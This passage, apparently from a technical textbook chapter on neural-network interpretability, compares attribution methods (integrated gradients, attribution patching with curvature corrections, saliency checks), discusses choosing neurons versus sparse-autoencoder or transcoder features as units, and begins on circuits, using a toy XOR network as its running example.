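On the XOR network, with (1, 1) as the input and (0, 0) as the baseline, both inputs rise together and s goes from 0 to 2. The gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the line and −1 on the second half, so it averages 0 and both inputs score 0. The scores add up to the change in y, which is also 0, but they don't show that changing either input alone would flip the answer. With (1, 0) as the baseline, x1 still scores 0 because it doesn't change, and x2 scores −1.

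The choice of baseline has the same effect in image networks. With a black baseline, x_i − b_i is 0 for every black pixel, so the pixel scores 0 even if the network relies on it to recognize a dark shape.

Sundararajan and his co-authors defended the method with axioms that any reasonable score should satisfy. One of these, *implementation invariance*, requires two networks with identical outputs on all inputs to receive identical scores. Otherwise, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains, the scores might carry information about a network's architecture. This is an odd requirement if the aim is to learn how a network computes its answer. For example, an alternative to the XOR network could use the hidden units k1 = ReLU(1 − s) and k2 = ReLU(s − 1) and the output y = 1 − k1 − k2. Both networks give the same output for all inputs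 between 0 and 1. With a baseline in that range, the method therefore assigns these inputs the same scores in both networks, even though the hidden units compute different things.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that several different sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that each proof fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance. A researcher therefore can't use the proofs to decide which path or baseline suits a particular question.

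Researchers can also average gradients with respect to activations, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the method to internal neurons. If a single unit moves from its value on one prompt to its value on another while the rest of the network responds as usual, completeness makes its score equal to the exact patching effect. Averaging over ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes for that unit, while patching takes only one forward pass. Moving all the units together shares the passes among them, but the scores can then differ from the effects of patching each unit alone. In the XOR network, moving x1 or x2 alone from (0, 0) raises y by 1, while moving them together gives each a score of 0.

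### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed *attribution patching* in 2023 as a fast approximation to activation patching. Let a be a unit's activation in the run that would receive the patch, a′ its activation on the other prompt, and M the output measure, such as a logit difference. The estimate is

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of M with respect to a)

where the gradient comes from the receiving run. When a is a vector, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so three passes can replace the hundreds of thousands of runs it would take to patch every neuron in GPT-2 small on a short prompt. Gradient times activation is the special case in which a′ is zero, with the sign reversed.

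Patching h2 from (1, 0) into (1, 1) changes its activation from 1 to 0. The gradient is −2, so the estimated effect is (0 − 1) × (−2) = 2. The actual effect is also 2, because y is a straight-line function of h2 when h1 stays the same.

| Method | What it needs | What it compares the unit with |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | One forward pass and the output weights | Zero, with the final rescaling fixed |
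| Gradient times activation | One forward and one backward pass | Zero |
| Integrated gradients | A forward and a backward pass at each point on the path | A chosen baseline |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | The unit's value on a second prompt |

### A wrong sign in the XOR network

Attribution patching can fail badly when the slope changes between a and a′. Suppose a researcher has set s to 0.5, a value that inputs of 0 and 1 never produce, and wants to know the effect of raising it to 2. This change lowers y from 0.5 to 0, so the true effect is −0.5.

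The gradient at 0.5 is 1, so attribution patching predicts a change of (2 − 0.5) × 1 = +1.5, which is three times too large and has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients gives the correct change by averaging the gradient between 0.5 and 2. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and −1 for the rest, so it averages −1/3, and 1.5 × (−1/3) = −0.5. In practice, software averages over a limited number of points, and ten evenly spaced points give −0.6 here.

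Adding a term for curvature, a common way to improve a straight-line estimate, leaves the estimate here at +1.5. The term is half the second derivative times the square of the change, and the second derivative at 0.5 is zero because the graph of y is straight on both sides of the kink at s = 1. Third and higher derivatives are also zero, so the network's behavior right around 0.5 would not reveal the problem, and a researcher has to evaluate the network on the other side of the kink.

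The problem also arises with ordinary inputs. Patching s from (1, 1) into (1, 0) raises s from 1 to 2 and lowers y by 1. At s = 1, common software treats the slope of h2 as zero, which makes the gradient of y equal to +1, so attribution patching predicts that y will rise by 1.

### Curvature in language models

Most recent language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so the slope changes gradually and the curvature at the starting point gives some warning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used this to work out where the errors come from. If δ is the change in a unit's activation, then

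true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation, and δᵀHδ is the curvature in the direction of the patch. For example, if the output measure is a³ and the patch raises a from 1 to 2, the true change is 7 and the gradient estimate is 3. The curvature term adds 3, which leaves a remainder of 1. The remainder is at most L × |δ|³ / 6, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the curvature changes between the original and patched activations. This bound requires the function to be smooth between them, so it doesn't apply across the XOR network's kink.

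The formula suggests a test for when to trust an estimate. Zhang and Wang define a *reliability score* as

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

Despite the name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. In the a³ example, the score is 3/3 = 1, which is a clear warning. In the XOR example, the score is 0/1.5 = 0, the best possible, even though the estimate has the wrong sign.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in the small language model Pythia-410M, looking for estimates that were off by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of these, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. Out of every 1,000 components, it would flag 400, including about 144 with such errors, and miss about 18 others. This makes the score useful for deciding what to check by patching, but not for deciding what to discard. Zhang and Wang report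 much better detection when they leave out the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects.

In GPT-2 small, one head in the fifth layer detects repeated names, which helps the model with the John and Mary task from the previous section. The head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest among the 144 heads. Attribution patching gave an estimate of 0.174 and a rank of 27th, so a researcher who looked only at the top 20 would have missed it. The reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. Adding the curvature term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

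Earlier corrections relied on the curvature of the patched unit's own activation function. Zhang and Wang argue that the error depends instead on how the rest of the network responds to the change. In the XOR network, for example, the unit s is a plain sum with no curvature of its own, and the bend in y comes from h2, later in the network. In three families of language models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which is worse than making no correction.

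### How well the correction works

Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate requires a second backward pass. Zhang and Wang found that the whole calculation took just under three times as long as attribution patching. They also tested a version that splits the patch into several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at each one. In the XOR example, five steps would give −0.3 instead of +1.5, because three of them start beyond the kink.

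The table gives their results for predicting the correct next token, either the name in the John and Mary task or the answer to a factual prompt. The error is the average for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
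| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, the patch changes the activations so much that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicts the curvature along the rest of the path, and the one-step correction more than doubles the error. On factual prompts, most of the error remains in every model. Integrated gradients with ten points per head, which would match patching exactly with enough points, still had an error of 40.6% for Gemma-2-2B. A curvature correction therefore does not guarantee accurate scores for the most important components.

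Where researchers measure a unit also affects how much correction it needs. The curvature term reduced the typical error by 56–67% for MLP neurons measured just before their nonlinear function, but by only 2–7% for neurons measured just after it. The estimates for this second group were already within about 4–6%.

Zhang and Wang emphasize that their method is practical for models with eight billion parameters or more. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so integrated gradients with ten points per head would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one graphics processor for a whole task. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours. But this comparison makes the method look faster than a comparison with exact patching would, since patching all the heads would take only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. The one-step correction saves time over patching when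 it covers all the heads in the same two backward passes, but the result then includes interactions between heads that change together, which patching one head alone does not. A five-step correction for a single head takes more passes than patching that head, so a researcher with only a few heads to check may as well patch them directly.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

Another approach is to patch a few units and use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many units' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. They therefore patched a small, representative sample of neurons and added the median error to every estimate they hadn't checked. They used their remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

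In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the average error by 17–26% with 256 measurements per layer, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample had to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

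They also found that a unit's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging attribution scores over a large dataset doesn't make the errors cancel out. On factual prompts, they measured attention heads' average errors on some prompts and added them to the heads' average estimates on others. This reduced the error of the average scores by 75–79% in two models. But on the task with names, it increased the error by 52% for one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers think the heads they chose to measure were unrepresentative.

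### Two robot models

Attribution patching may work well in one model and fail in a similar one. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", replacing an object with one that wasn't in the scene, or deleting the text. They measured the output as the difference between the model's movements and a recorded demonstration. They estimated each layer's effect with attribution patching, then checked these estimates by patching a selection of layers.

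For GR00T N1.7, the estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects from patching. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero. Reversing directions in the instructions for π0.5 had the largest positive estimated effect of any change, but its exact effect was negative. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013 while the exact effects were strongly negative.

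Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation for π0.5 only to 0.097, so they don't account for the whole mismatch. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the model may respond to direction words through some kind of threshold, as the XOR network does at s = 1, but they didn't test this. The comparison doesn't identify the cause because the two models differ in several ways, including how the instruction reaches the part that plans movements, but it shows that a researcher can't assume attribution patching works in a new model without patching at least some units to check.

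### Saliency maps and randomized weights

A more basic problem with some attribution methods is that their results barely depend on what the network has learned. Researchers noticed this in *saliency maps*, images that show how strongly each pixel contributed to an image network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a simple test: replace a trained network's weights with random ones, either in a single layer at a time or progressively through the whole network, and compare the maps before and after. Since the weights hold everything the network learned, a useful map should change.

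*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradient values at each ReLU as the gradient passes back through the network. Its maps look sharp and often outline the object, but a map can do this just by following edges in the image, without reflecting how the network recognized the object.

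Later work narrowed the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomized weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the images. It used images containing two objects and trained networks to classify one or the other, so only one object determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and produced different maps for a random network, so it passed the test, as ordinary gradients did.

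Failing the test on a given set of images is a good reason to distrust the maps for those images. Passing it is weak evidence that the maps are trustworthy, because any score that depends on the weights will change when the weights do. For example, a rule with no justification, such as scoring each hidden unit of the XOR network by the cube of its output weight, would pass easily.

### An impossibility theorem

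In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that even when an attribution method is complete and *linear*, both desirable properties, a person who uses its scores to infer how a model behaves may do no better than by guessing at random. Linearity means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. It covers questions such as how the model responds to small changes in an input, whether it relies on a misleading feature, and what someone would have to change to get a different decision.

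Integrated gradients meet both conditions. So does SHAP, a popular method that adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output each one causes. Yet on the XOR network, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), both methods score both inputs 0. In SHAP, x1 raises y by 1 when it comes first and lowers it by 1 when it comes second, so its average is 0. A network that always outputs 0 would get the same scores. Changing x1 flips the XOR network's output but does nothing in the other network, so someone who saw only the scores could only guess whether changing x1 would change the output.

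The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but it doesn't show that they fail on most trained networks. It also doesn't cover every score in this section. Direct logit attribution is more reliable because, once the rescaling is fixed, the rest is a known weighted sum rather than an arbitrary function. Attribution patching isn't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it either, but the XOR example shows that it can still get the sign wrong.

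Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They found that this can work better than many complicated attribution methods. In the example above, a single run with x1 set to 0 is enough. For units inside a network, the equivalent is to use attribution scores to choose candidates and then patch them.

### Scores that predict interventions

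A proposal from 2026 makes such predictions part of what it means for a score to be faithful. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the score predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- *Validity*: training prepared the model for the states that the intervention creates.

Gradient scores often don't measure what people want to know, because they describe the effects of tiny changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if something were removed. Methods that replace a word with zeros or a random token are often invalid because the model may never have encountered such an input, so its response may reveal little about the original word's role.

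In the XOR network, either condition can hold without the other. When a researcher patches h2 from (1, 0) into (1, 1), attribution patching predicts the effect exactly, but no input produces the resulting combination of h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. When the researcher patches s from (1, 1) into (1, 0), the hidden units take a combination of values that occurs on a real input, but attribution patching predicts an effect of +1 and the actual effect is −1.

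Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet both conditions for certain scores. During training, they hid random tokens and had the model fill them in, so hiding a token later to measure its importance creates a familiar situation. They also added a layer just before the output that divides each logit into contributions from labeled concepts and a remainder:

logit = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + ... + remainder

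Because the logit is a plain sum of the concepts' contributions, removing a concept at that layer changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution. The model's reported average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The validity condition is hard for existing models to meet. Nobody trained GPT-2 on patched activations, so under a strict reading most scores for its heads and neurons can't be faithful, however accurately they predict the results of patching. That seems too strict when the goal is to learn what a head contributes to the calculation, since a patch can measure this correctly even in a state the network never reaches by itself, as it does for h2. The condition makes more sense for claims about how a model would behave in use, where its response to an unfamiliar state could be misleading.

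Steerling-8B's exact scores also cover only its last step. An ordinary transformer underneath determines how strongly each concept is present, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to explain every neuron or attention head. A score can measure exactly how much the concept "sports" added to a word's logit without explaining how the earlier layers detected that the text was about sports.

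## Choosing the unit of attribution: neurons or learned features

Every attribution score is assigned to a unit, so researchers have to choose the units before they compute the scores. Even a complete record of a network's activations doesn't determine that choice, because researchers can rewrite the same activations in other coordinates and then attribute the output to different units.

### Rotating a layer

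Take the hidden units h1 and h2 of the XOR network (h3 has no effect on the output) and rotate them:

- u = 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2
- v = −0.8·h1 + 0.6·h2

The output is now y = −u − 2v, which equals h1 − 2·h2 on every input. On (1, 0), multiplying each activation by its output weight gives attributions of 1 for h1 and 0 for h2. In the new coordinates, the same calculation gives −0.6 for u and 1.6 for v. Both pairs add up to the correct output, 1.

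The same trick works wherever one linear map feeds another. If a layer computes a = W·x and the next step computes V·a, then for any rotation R

(V·R⁻¹)·(R·W)·x = V·W·x

Every layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through matrices. If we rotate the activations a by a matrix R and adjust those matrices to compensate, the activations become R·a and the output doesn't change. This still works with the rescaling steps in models such as Llama, because they depend on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, and any fixed multipliers can go into the neighboring matrices. So nothing in the model's calculation makes the 100th number in the residual stream a more natural unit than some mixture of all the numbers.

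Neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In the XOR network, ReLU receives s and s − 1, which are 2 and 1 on the input (1, 1). If we rotate these two numbers before ReLU instead of after it, they become 2 and −1. ReLU then turns the −1 into 0, and the output is −2 instead of 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term *privileged basis* for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

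### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *polysemantic* neuron responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), the pieces of text that activate such a neuron most fall into groups with different meanings. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from a small version of Google's Gemma 3. One neuron in layer 16 responds both to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose. Another responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software.

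The usual explanation is *superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features if it lets their directions overlap. Two numbers can hold three features this way, for example in the directions

- f1 = (1, 0)
- f2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- f3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three feature directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, later units can multiply the activations by its direction, add up the results and apply ReLU. If only f1 is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5 before ReLU and 1, 0 and 0 after it, which is correct. If f1 and f2 are both active, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, they cancel, and both activations are 0, just as they would be if no feature were active. Superposition works well only when few features are active at once. Neither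 of the two activations stands for a single feature, since the first one changes with all three.

Nick Cammarata proposed a different explanation in a 2026 article for the interpretability company Goodfire. On his account, a neuron responds to a chain of patterns, each related to the one before, and the ends of the chain look unrelated. For example, it might respond to the letters "iy", to "diy", which contains them, and to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain them but means the same as "diy". If this is common, many supposedly polysemantic neurons have a single explanation that researchers have missed, and there is less need to replace neurons as the unit of attribution.

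### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, a natural response is to look for the overlapping directions. A *sparse autoencoder* does this with two linear maps and a nonlinear function between them. For an activation vector x, it computes

- z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each number in z is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. There are many more features than numbers in x, often 16 to 64 times as many. Training minimizes

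loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (z1 + z2 + ... + zm)

averaged over many recorded activations. The first term is the *reconstruction error*. The second penalizes activity, so that only a few features are active for any one x. (Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W_dec.) A common variant, called TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest features.

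In the two-dimensional example, an autoencoder that has learned f1, f2 and f3 can describe an activation equal to f2 with one active feature, while the original coordinates require two numbers. However, the penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of every active feature. With λ = 0.2, giving f2 its true strength of 1 produces a loss of 0.2, while a value of 0.9 produces a lower loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19.

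In practice, the reconstruction x̂ also leaves out part of the activation x, so replacing x with x̂ slightly changes the network being studied. A researcher can instead keep the difference x − x̂ as an extra term, but that term is then a unit with no label.

An autoencoder's loss rewards reproducing the activations, whether or not the network uses them, so an autoencoder trained on all three hidden units of the XOR network would have to represent the unused unit h3.

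### Labels and scores

A learned feature is a direction that doesn't come with a description. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure to write descriptions and test them. They collect up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model for a short description. A second model is given only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts whether each one does. The feature's *interpretability score* is the accuracy of these predictions, and random guessing would give 0.5.

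Features have done well on tests like this. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes an early success, in which researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, researchers applied the method to the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. Most features also didn't closely match any single neuron, since for 82% of them even the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

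A good score on an automated interpretability test shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the description names a single concept or that the network uses the feature. *DUNE* reports a neuron that scored 0.93 on such a test even though it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

### Transcoders

A *transcoder* looks much like a sparse autoencoder but has a different target. It receives an MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output, again by way of a few active features. An autoencoder describes the state at one point in the network, while a transcoder imitates a step of the calculation. It can therefore ignore anything like h3. (Cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to the outputs of several layers, are the basis of many attribution graphs.)

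But a transcoder may reproduce the step's outputs through a different computation. A transcoder for the XOR network could use k1 = ReLU(1 − s) and k2 = ReLU(s − 1), the hidden units of the previous section's alternative network, which produces the same outputs. These features are also sparser than the network's own units: over the four inputs, k1 and k2 are active twice in total, while h1 and h2 are active four times. A sparsity penalty would therefore favor k1 and k2, even though they misrepresent how the network computes its outputs.

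### Features found in random networks

If learned features are the network's own units, they should depend on what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the activations had no consistent relation to the text.

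For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more in small models. A random network still gives the word "dog" roughly similar activations each time it appears, so the description "active on the word dog" predicts them very well.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in which tokens activated each feature. Features in the trained model's later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while most features in the random versions stayed tied to one token or a few. These narrow features may also correctly describe a random network, which passes along the structure of its input without adding much. The result is therefore a strong reason not to treat the average score as evidence of learned computation, but only a weak reason to doubt a particular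 feature that responds to an idea expressed in many different words.

### Features with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues first trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 active features out of a possible 3,200. When all features were equally common, one popular kind of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions, while another kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three kinds 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance in this case, so explained variance did not distinguish TopK from the others.

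They then used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.88 for interpretability and the ordinary ones 0.90. The restricted versions also did about as well when researchers edited features to change one fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, without changing others.

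The restriction still left a lot of room for learning. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction starts out almost perpendicular to any given target, but it can move to a similarity of 0.6 with that target while staying within the limit (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

An autoencoder with completely fixed random directions is a better test, and it gave mixed results. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder of the same kind, and scored 0.57–0.62 on fact editing, compared with 0.72–0.74. But both reached 0.70 when the task was to pick the single feature that best identified a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, as some of the dead salmon's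 voxels matched the photographs.

Korznikov and colleagues present these findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. That seems right, because training did improve several of the scores. They didn't test transcoders. They also cite studies in which autoencoders' features were sensitive to their settings and random starting weights, which counts somewhat against the idea that the features were already in the network.

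### Learned features compared with plain probes

Learned features might be useful even if they aren't exactly the network's own units. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes to solve 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, from a model's activations. Some probes used the original activations and others used a small selection of learned features. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples.

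With plenty of training data, a probe on learned features was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes among the options slightly lowered average performance on new examples. They also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some of the labels were wrong, although a short list of meaningful features ought to be an advantage in these cases. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance when they were in another language.

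An autoencoder can't add information about x, because it computes its features from x, and it discards some of what was there. A probe trained on labeled examples can find the relevant direction without an autoencoder. The argument for autoencoders is that researchers often have no labels, because they don't know what to look for. A list of features can suggest that a classifier relies on gender, or that a dataset contains a misleading pattern, even if nobody thought to check. Kantamneni and colleagues mention studies that used features to find and remove bias in classifiers. When they explored this kind of use themselves, the features at first seemed good at revealing misleading correlations and poor data, but simple methods without an autoencoder then gave similar results. They don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks, but the claim that autoencoders find unknown concepts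 needs a comparison with simpler methods.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers may have dismissed neurons too early. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, chooses between words like "is" and "are" after "The parent" or "The parents". They ranked units by attribution score, left the highest-scoring ones unchanged and set each of the others to its average. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

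Earlier comparisons had mostly used the numbers in the MLP's output vector as "neurons". These numbers come after a linear map, so, like u and v, they have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just after the nonlinear function and needed about one-hundredth as many units. They also switched from integrated gradients to RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier when it calculates gradients. About 200 neurons then preserved the preference almost perfectly, which was roughly as few units as they needed with the autoencoder features they tested.

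Using the model's neurons also introduces no reconstruction error, but a circuit with few neurons isn't necessarily readable. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution method selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of most of these groups affected the answer as their labels suggested, and changing one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. These results are good evidence about the 23 neurons but provide little about the other 234.

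Neurons can also be polysemantic and still form a small circuit. The agreement test measures how many units a behavior needs, and a neuron needed for choosing "are" can do something quite different in a chemistry text.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for small groups of neurons without choosing the behaviors in advance. They scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, using gradient times activation, and grouped neurons that were often important on the same prompts. On new prompts, a group passed if

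- removing it changed the prediction substantially, and
- keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers left the prediction nearly the same.

A few neurons that ranked among the most important on more than 20% of prompts were always kept, and the whole set of layers also had to matter. The measure of change was the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

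One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, except four of the neurons that always stayed in, produced a median divergence of only 0.053. Another group, of eight neurons, is involved in adding numbers. The group seems to be the natural unit in these cases, since removing any single neuron from the "an" group makes almost no difference.

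Groups of up to 128 neurons passed on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. Even a group that passes accounts only for what certain layers contribute to the prediction. Of the explained prompts, 31% involved common phrases such as "each other", the largest share, and about 3% involved retrieving information or calculating. Shilov and colleagues caution that 10.3% isn't an upper limit, because their method covers only the last token and may miss groups. The result supports neurons as units for some behaviors, but it doesn't settle whether they suit most others, since about nine in ten prompts still have no such explanation.

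### Training networks to have readable units

Researchers can try to train a network to have readable units instead of looking for them in a finished network. Anthropic did this in 2022 with an activation function called SoLU, which raised the share of neurons that human raters found interpretable from 35% to 60%. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that work, features that don't match any neuron may still be present and take effect when the readable ones are inactive. This is possible because SoLU suppresses weaker activations, but a later step scales them up again.

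A more recent approach forces most of the weights to be zero during training, as Gao and colleagues did in 2025. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can go through them one by one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines two neurons from a circuit that closes quoted strings in computer code. One is active on double quotation marks and the other on single ones. The paper also tests another model on simple stories. One of that model's neurons responds to verbs of speaking and has 86 nonzero input weights, compared with 768 for an MLP neuron in GPT-2 small.

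*Sparse Transformer* (2026) traces a whole circuit in a model with sparse neurons. Early neurons respond to words such as "for" and "something", others represent a named character's hunger, and later ones raise the score of "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its activation made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. This fits the neuron's proposed role, though such an extreme value may also disrupt the model in other ways. We also can't tell from hand-picked circuits what share of a model's neurons are this clear, and training a new model to be readable doesn't explain the units of an existing one.

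Madsen and colleagues chose the units for Steerling-8B, the model with a built-in layer of labeled concepts, instead of leaving the network to learn them. They assembled a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. They report that the concept layer adds about 4% to the model's parameters and that the loss in performance stays small as models grow, but these are a company's claims about its own product. A fixed list also limits the explanation to concepts that somebody thought to include, and everything else ends up in the unlabeled remainder.

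### Decomposing weights instead of activations

All the learned features so far depend on the inputs whose activations a researcher recorded. Weights are the same for every input, so some researchers decompose those instead. A neuron's output weights, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, show how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's score. If the neuron mixes several concepts, this list may be a jumble of words. Researchers can rotate the weight vector in search of directions that affect only a few tokens strongly. A suitable measure is *kurtosis*, which for values that average about zero is

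kurtosis = average of the fourth powers / (average of the squares)²

For 100 tokens, a direction that raises half the scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 has a kurtosis of 1, while one that changes a single token's score has a kurtosis of about 100. The search requires no forward passes, but without them it can't show whether a direction matters on any real input or whether later layers cancel its effect.

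A broader approach splits the weights of the whole network into parts that add up to the original, and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few parts. The XOR network splits into three parts, each containing the bias of one hidden unit (h1, h2 or h3) and the weights that connect it to the input and output. Only the input (1, 1) needs the h2 part. No input needs the h3 part, so this criterion gives no reason to keep it, whereas an autoencoder's loss does. In a larger network, a single part could span many neurons. The parts leave no reconstruction error if they add up exactly, but any matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the result depends on how one measures simplicity and which inputs one uses to decide which parts are needed.

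## Circuits and attribution graphs

An attribution score shows how much a unit mattered for an output, but not which earlier units activated it or which later units it affected. To explain a behavior as a series of steps, researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of the network's computation graph that produces the behavior.

### Nodes, edges and faithfulness

The *nodes* are the units a researcher has chosen, and an *edge* runs from one node to a later one that reads its output. In a transformer, each node has an edge to nearly every later node, because they all share the residual stream. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes GPT-2 small as a graph of 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the logits. The graph has about 32,000 edges, partly because each head has separate incoming edges for its *queries*, *keys* and *values*. The queries and keys determine where the head attends,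 and the values are the information it moves.

A circuit keeps only some of these edges. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it, usually by patching in activations from a second prompt, and see how much of the behavior remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

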